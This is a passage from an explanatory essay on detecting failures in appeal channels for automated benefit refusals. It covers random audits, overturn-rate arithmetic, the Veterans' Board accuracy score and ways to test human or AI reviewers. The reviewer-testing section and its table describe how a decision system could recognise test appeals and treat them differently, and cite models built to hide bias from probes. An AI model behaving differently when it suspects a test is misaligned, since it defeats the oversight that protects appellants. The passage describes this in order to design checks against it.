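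The correction should also include people who never appealed. If the 5,000 appellants were a quarter of those the software refused, another 15,000 people were refused and did not appeal. If the same share of those refusals were wrong, the agency owes money to about 9,000 people who haven't asked for it. The number may be lower, because people with weaker cases may have been less likely to appeal, but the agency can find out by running the corrected program on their files.

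It should then pay them without waiting for an application, because a letter inviting them to apply again would bring back the obstacles that kept many of them from appealing. Automatic correction also reduces reviewers' workload, since people who have already been paid have no reason to appeal.

The agency owed the 9,000 extra payments from the start, though officials may object that the budget has no room for them. A better objection is that the record can be out of date or incomplete. Some people will have moved or died. Medicare officials said they would still have to check that a supplier had delivered the oxygen before paying for it. In most cases, an agency can make such checks itself and contact the person only when it needs something from them.

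Automatic correction suits errors in arithmetic, dates or identity, where the right answer follows from the record. If the mistake was a matter of judgement, such as giving too little weight to doctors' letters, the agency should instead offer everyone affected a new review and waive the deadline.

Rerunning the program may also show that some people received money because of the same error. The agency should not take the money back automatically, since that would be a new decision against them. They would need notice, a chance to answer and a right of appeal, because the corrected program could be wrong about them too.

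All of this depends on somebody noticing the error, and no reversal will reveal one that affects only people who never appeal.

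## How would anyone know that an appeal channel has failed?

Many organisations watch their overturn rate for signs of trouble and usually take a fall as good news. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 appeals an agency received last year deserved to succeed, and its reviewers reversed exactly those 500 refusals. This year its overturn rate has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent, which could have happened in at least three ways.

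| What changed | Appeals | Deserved appeals | Refusals reversed | Deserved appeals that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions improved | 625 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| More people filed weak appeals | 2,500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Reviewers stopped reading properly | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 300 |

The agency knows how many appeals it received and how many decisions it reversed, but not how many appeals deserved to succeed. In this example, the number of appeals helps show what changed, but in practice several things usually change at once. If first decisions improved while chatbots led to more weak appeals, the agency could receive 1,000 appeals and correctly reverse 200 decisions. Its figures would then match the bottom row.

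### What an overturn rate can prove

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 people, 1 per cent of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the appealed refusals. That proves 800 errors. Nobody has checked the 99,000 refusals that were not appealed, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent, if all of those were right, to 99.8 per cent, if all were wrong.

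In general, if a is the appeal rate, v is the overturn rate and reviewers never make mistakes, the true share of wrongful refusals lies between

av and av + (1 − a)

If the overturn rate were 20 per cent instead of 80, the range would be almost the same, from 0.2 to 99.2 per cent. The range narrows only if more people appeal, and even if half of those who could appeal did, it would still be 50 percentage points wide.

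Reversal rates can miss large differences between judges, as they did in American immigration courts. David Hausman compared immigration judges using records of more than 2 million cases. Some ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues but were no more likely to have their decisions reversed, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015). The harsher judges also ruled sooner, which left people less time to find a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appeal. In *The failure of immigration appeals*, Hausman concludes that the appeals board seldom reviews the orders that most need review. The difference in deportation rates doesn't show which judges were right.

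### Checking refusals that nobody appealed

A random audit is a careful re-examination of first decisions chosen by chance, whether or not anyone appealed them. Suppose the agency picks 400 of its 99,000 unappealed refusals at random, investigates each one fully and finds that 40 were wrong. That is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. The agency therefore made roughly 7,000 to 12,800 errors on top of the 800 that appeals revealed. Appeals corrected somewhere between 6 and 10 per cent of its wrongful refusals, although reviewers sided with four in five of the people who appealed.

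If a full review costs $150, the audit costs $60,000, while reviewing all 99,000 refusals would cost nearly $15 million. The margin of error depends almost entirely on sample size, so an agency ten times as large could get the same precision for the same money.

A sample may miss errors that affect small groups. If 2 per cent of the refusals went to people who speak a minority language, a sample of 400 would include about eight of them. Even if a quarter of that group's refusals were wrong, there would be a 10 per cent chance of finding no errors among the eight. The agency should therefore sample extra cases from groups that seldom appeal, particularly since its software may have shifted errors onto them.

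The United States already does this for unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, state agencies draw random samples of paid and refused claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, that each state's sample includes at least 150 refusals a year in each of three categories: too little past pay, the reason for leaving a job, and other conditions such as looking for work. The investigators read the file, conduct new interviews and collect new evidence. Over ten years, they found that between 9 and 19 per cent of refusals were wrong.

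The audit can also show where the errors come from. In 2023, 11 per cent of refusals based on too little past pay were wrong. In one group, the state had recalculated the person's pay before the audit but had not counted earnings from outside the standard period (many states allow these earnings to count). O'Rourke's figures imply that this group made up 7 per cent of the refusals but 36 per cent of the wrongful ones. O'Rourke suggests that recalculated cases may be harder, with incomplete wage records.

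The Labor Department also publishes an adjusted rate, which leaves out errors that an appeal or the state itself had corrected before the case was sampled. The gap between the two rates directly measures how much error the existing channel corrects, though it misses appeals that succeed later. The audit is also limited because investigators check only the kind of reason the state gave, so some people they count as wrongly refused may have been ineligible for a different reason.

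### What counts as an error

An audit's result also depends on what the auditors count. In California, auditors found an error in 97 per cent of the refusals made because the person had earned too little, but only 26 per cent of those refusals were wrongful. Most of the errors were failures to follow the rules on alternative earnings periods for people who did not qualify anyway.

The American food aid programme, SNAP, has a similar audit of decisions to refuse, end or suspend benefits. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives an error rate of 44.5 per cent for fiscal 2023, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17 per cent of cases. The higher figure includes late decisions and faulty letters, which also matter for appeals, but an agency should publish the two figures separately. In fiscal 2024 the broader rate ranged from 7 per cent in South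 Dakota to 82 per cent in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

SNAP's better-known measure, the payment error rate, covers only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out families who were wrongly refused. USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62 per cent for fiscal 2025, well above the 6 per cent threshold set by Congress, and promised consequences for "state waste". If states face penalties for mistaken payments but not for mistaken refusals, the safest course for an official with a doubtful application is to refuse it.

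### A 94 per cent accuracy score

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how a random audit can go wrong. The Board hears appeals against the Department of Veterans Affairs' decisions on disability pay and other benefits, and veterans who lose there can go to a special federal court. For years, staff lawyers read a random 5 to 10 per cent of the Board's draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. The Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate.

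Because the drafts were chosen at random, researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases as in an experiment. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) made this comparison using nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court, or on how often the court reversed the Board or sent the case back.

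The high score is compatible with the frequent reversals. The Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8 per cent of its decisions. If they appealed 8 per cent and the court sent back 80 per cent of those, it would have found fault with 6.4 per cent of all decisions, which is consistent with an accuracy score of 93 per cent. Accuracy could also be much lower, because nobody outside the Board has checked the decisions that veterans did not appeal.

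The stronger evidence against the score comes from decisions that both the staff lawyers and the court examined. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the lawyers identified defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When the lawyers had found no error and the veteran appealed, the court reversed the decision or sent it back three-quarters of the time.

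The researchers blame the programme's two conflicting jobs. Each error the lawyers flagged gave a judge the chance to fix a decision but also lowered the score the Board relied on when it answered to Congress. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the programme "failed on its own terms" and served to reassure outside overseers. David Ames, who had run the review office, calls the score "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). In 2018 the Board decided 62 per cent more cases than the year before and still reported 94 per cent accuracy.

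A later GAO audit found many of the same problems. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress that the Board counted only errors it considered "undebatable", and that most of the review lawyers and their chief had to agree on each one. On that standard, the Board scored 91.9 per cent in fiscal 2022 for cases under its newer appeals system. Over the previous few years, the court had sent back about 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed. One official calculated the score, and nobody checked it. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, and it didn't know whether judges corrected the errors its lawyers pointed out.

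The Board can reasonably object that the court's figures are not error rates either. About three-quarters of the reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations, and the court reversed outright only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals it received each year. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, go further, arguing that most of the court's output is wasted effort because it returns so many cases just for better reasons. But court officials told GAO that when both sides agree to send a case back, the department has generally accepted that it made an error or needs more information. Following the returned cases to the end and counting how many veterans then received more money would help settle this.

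Some of the problems are now fixed. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that GAO has since updated, reports that a second official now certifies the calculation and that judges must say whether they will correct each error. The Board has also given its accuracy rate a less misleading name, the "quality assurance rate". The Board still refuses to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, because it fears this would threaten their independence.

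The definition of an error can also make an accuracy score too low. In 2002 GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* criticised the Board for understating its accuracy by counting formatting mistakes as errors. The department that makes the first decisions has its own accuracy score, which MeriTalk puts at 94.02 per cent in 2026, in an article on how automation has sped up claims. Nobody can say whether that score is good without knowing what counts as an error and who checks.

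### Testing the reviewers

Audits find wrong decisions after the fact. An agency can also test its reviewers, human or AI, by giving them appeals without revealing that the appeals are tests.

| Test | What it detects | Main cost | How a system that recognises tests could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same appeal to two reviewers | Results that depend on who reads the file | A second review, and a third if they disagree | Spot the repeat and copy the first answer |
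| Invented appeals with known answers | Reviewers who miss decisive evidence | Experts to build believable files | Notice that the appellant appears in no other records |
| Same facts in a different style | Favouritism towards polished writing | Someone to check that the facts have not changed | Match the two versions and answer alike |
| Attacks by paid outsiders | Tricks that nobody inside had thought of | Fees, and a safe copy of the system to attack | Handle the copy more carefully than real cases |
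| Random audit of past refusals | Wrongful refusals, appealed or not | Full investigations with new evidence | Very hard, if the choice comes after the decision |

An agency can estimate the minimum error rate of its appeal decisions by sending the same appeals to two reviewers. Suppose they disagree on 50 of 200 appeals. If each appeal has a right answer, at least one reviewer is wrong in each disagreement, so at least 50 of the 400 decisions, or 12.5 per cent, are wrong. The true figure could be higher, because both reviewers can make the same mistake. Running the same AI model twice is a weaker test, since it will tend to repeat its errors, so the agency should use a different model or a person for the second review. A third reviewer should settle each disagreement so that the appellant doesn't lose by chance.

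Curda describes a cheaper method at Social Security, which has mapped the kinds of error each of its judges makes to see whether a problem belongs to one judge or to many. But judges see different cases, so some differences between them don't indicate a problem. Duplicate appeals avoid that difficulty. They might also address the Veterans' Board's concern about independence if the agency published only the overall rate of disagreement and put no pressure on individual judges.

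Invented appeals can show whether reviewers have stopped reading. The agency might place 50 in the queue, each with a document on page 30 that should win the appeal. If reviewers reverse only 15 of those refusals, a falling overturn rate can't be taken as a sign that the original decisions are improving. The agency should also include some appeals that ought to fail, because otherwise a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score. Invented appeals take reviewers' time away from real appellants, so an agency that decides 4,000 appeals a month could reasonably add 50, but not 1,000.

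The earlier comparison of plain and eloquent appeals also works when nobody knows which appeals deserve to succeed. Suppose that among 200 pairs, only the eloquent version wins in 30 and only the plain version wins in six. If style made no difference, those 36 pairs would split about evenly, and chance would hardly ever produce a split of 30 to six. Across all 200 pairs, the eloquent versions' success rate is 12 percentage points higher, and the agency can examine the 36 pairs with different outcomes to find out why.

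An agency can hire outsiders to attack the appeal channel as dishonest appellants would, using hidden instructions, forged documents and mass filing. It should also pay some of them to act like ordinary people who are tired, have poor English and want to appeal from a phone. These testers may find that the link in the refusal letter doesn't work. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists but not how often anyone exploits it, and a team that finds nothing may not have tried hard enough.

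A decision system can defeat these tests without intending to. If developers keep whichever version scores best on invented appeals, they may end up with one that reviews a file carefully only when it looks like an invented appeal, for example because its documents are unusually tidy. Slack and colleagues built models that hid their racial bias from tools that probed them, which shows that software can learn to treat test cases differently.

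Random audits are much harder to defeat because the system makes its decision before anyone chooses which cases to examine. The organisation could still alter the file afterwards, so it should lock the record before an outsider chooses the cases. Audits also help check the other tests. If a reviewer gets 95 per cent of invented appeals right but an audit finds only 80 per cent of its real decisions correct in cases of similar difficulty, the organisation should suspect that the invented appeals are easy to recognise.

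### Which figures to publish together

Published figures often leave out what an outsider needs to judge an appeal channel. American insurers must now post how often they refuse prior authorisation. MedCity News (2026) reports that KFF used these figures to calculate refusal rates of 12 to 18 per cent across three kinds of plan for 2025, but the insurers don't have to show which services they refuse most. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* reports at least 5,881 appeals to independent reviewers but not how many succeeded, because the government withholds small numbers.

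An organisation could expose most silent failures by publishing a few figures together. The examples below are for the agency with 100,000 refusals.

| Figure | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate by group | 1.2% of people refused in English, 0.2% in other languages | People who cannot use the channel |
| Error rate in unappealed refusals | 10%, give or take 3 points | Mistakes that appeals never reach |
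| Share decided on a full record | 70% | Rulings made without the evidence |
| Overturn rate on a full record | 75% | How often appeals win on their merits |
| Time from refusal to remedy | Half within 5 months, a tenth over 14 | Delays before and after the ruling |
| Share of rulings carried out | 85% | Wins that change nothing |

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A low appeal rate in one group may mean that the agency treats the group well, so it should be read alongside an audit of the same group. Overturn rates should be read alongside the share of cases decided on a full record, because default decisions inflate them. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights decided 84.4 per cent of all cases against platforms, but 72.1 per cent of those it reviewed on the substance.

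Time to remedy should run until the person receives the money or treatment, or gets the account back. If the measure stops at the ruling, an agency can look fast by sending cases back for more work. A bill in the U.S. Congress would make the Department of Veterans Affairs report how long claims wait after its appeals board returns them, including claims that are still waiting. Leaving those out would make the average wait look shorter, because the worst cases would not count while they remained stuck.

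### Who should hold the data and the power to stop the system

The organisation that makes the first decisions has to collect most of this data, but it should not be the only one to hold it. At the Veterans' Board, the same office decided what counted as an error, looked for errors and calculated the score. An outside body, such as a regulator or a public auditor, should at least decide what counts as an error, choose the sample and keep its own copy of the results. It can also see counts that are too small to publish without identifying people, and publish totals that combine several years or insurers instead.

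Abiri wants reviewers to have a guaranteed right of access to the record, and wants a public register of appeals, outcomes and the resulting rule changes. The register would make it harder to pay successful appellants without changing the rule. Abiri also warns that oversight bodies can lose their independence when they rely on data from the company they oversee.

Someone also needs the power to suspend a failing system. The organisation using it can act fastest and should be able to switch it off, but it may be saving money on every wrongful refusal, so a regulator or a court should also be able to order a suspension. A regulator that receives the audit results can act before anyone has appealed, whereas a court usually has to wait for someone to sue.

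A suspension does not have to stop payments. The software could keep approving clear cases while staff decide every case that might be refused, and people already receiving a benefit could keep it until a staff member had reviewed their case. New applicants might wait longer, which is a serious hardship for someone with no income.

A fixed limit on wrong refusals would make it harder for officials to explain away a bad result, but it has to allow for chance in the audit sample. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent. If an audit finds 40 errors in 400 refusals, the true rate is probably at least 7 per cent, and the regulator should suspend automated refusals. If it finds 24, the rate is probably between 3.7 and 8.3 per cent, and the regulator should order a sample of 1,600, which would halve the margin of error. A limit also gives the organisation a reason to argue for a narrower definition of error,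 so the organisation should not write the definition.

The organisation may reply, perhaps correctly, that its staff would make as many mistakes as the software. If so, suspending the software would help nobody, so the auditors should regularly check refusals by staff as well.
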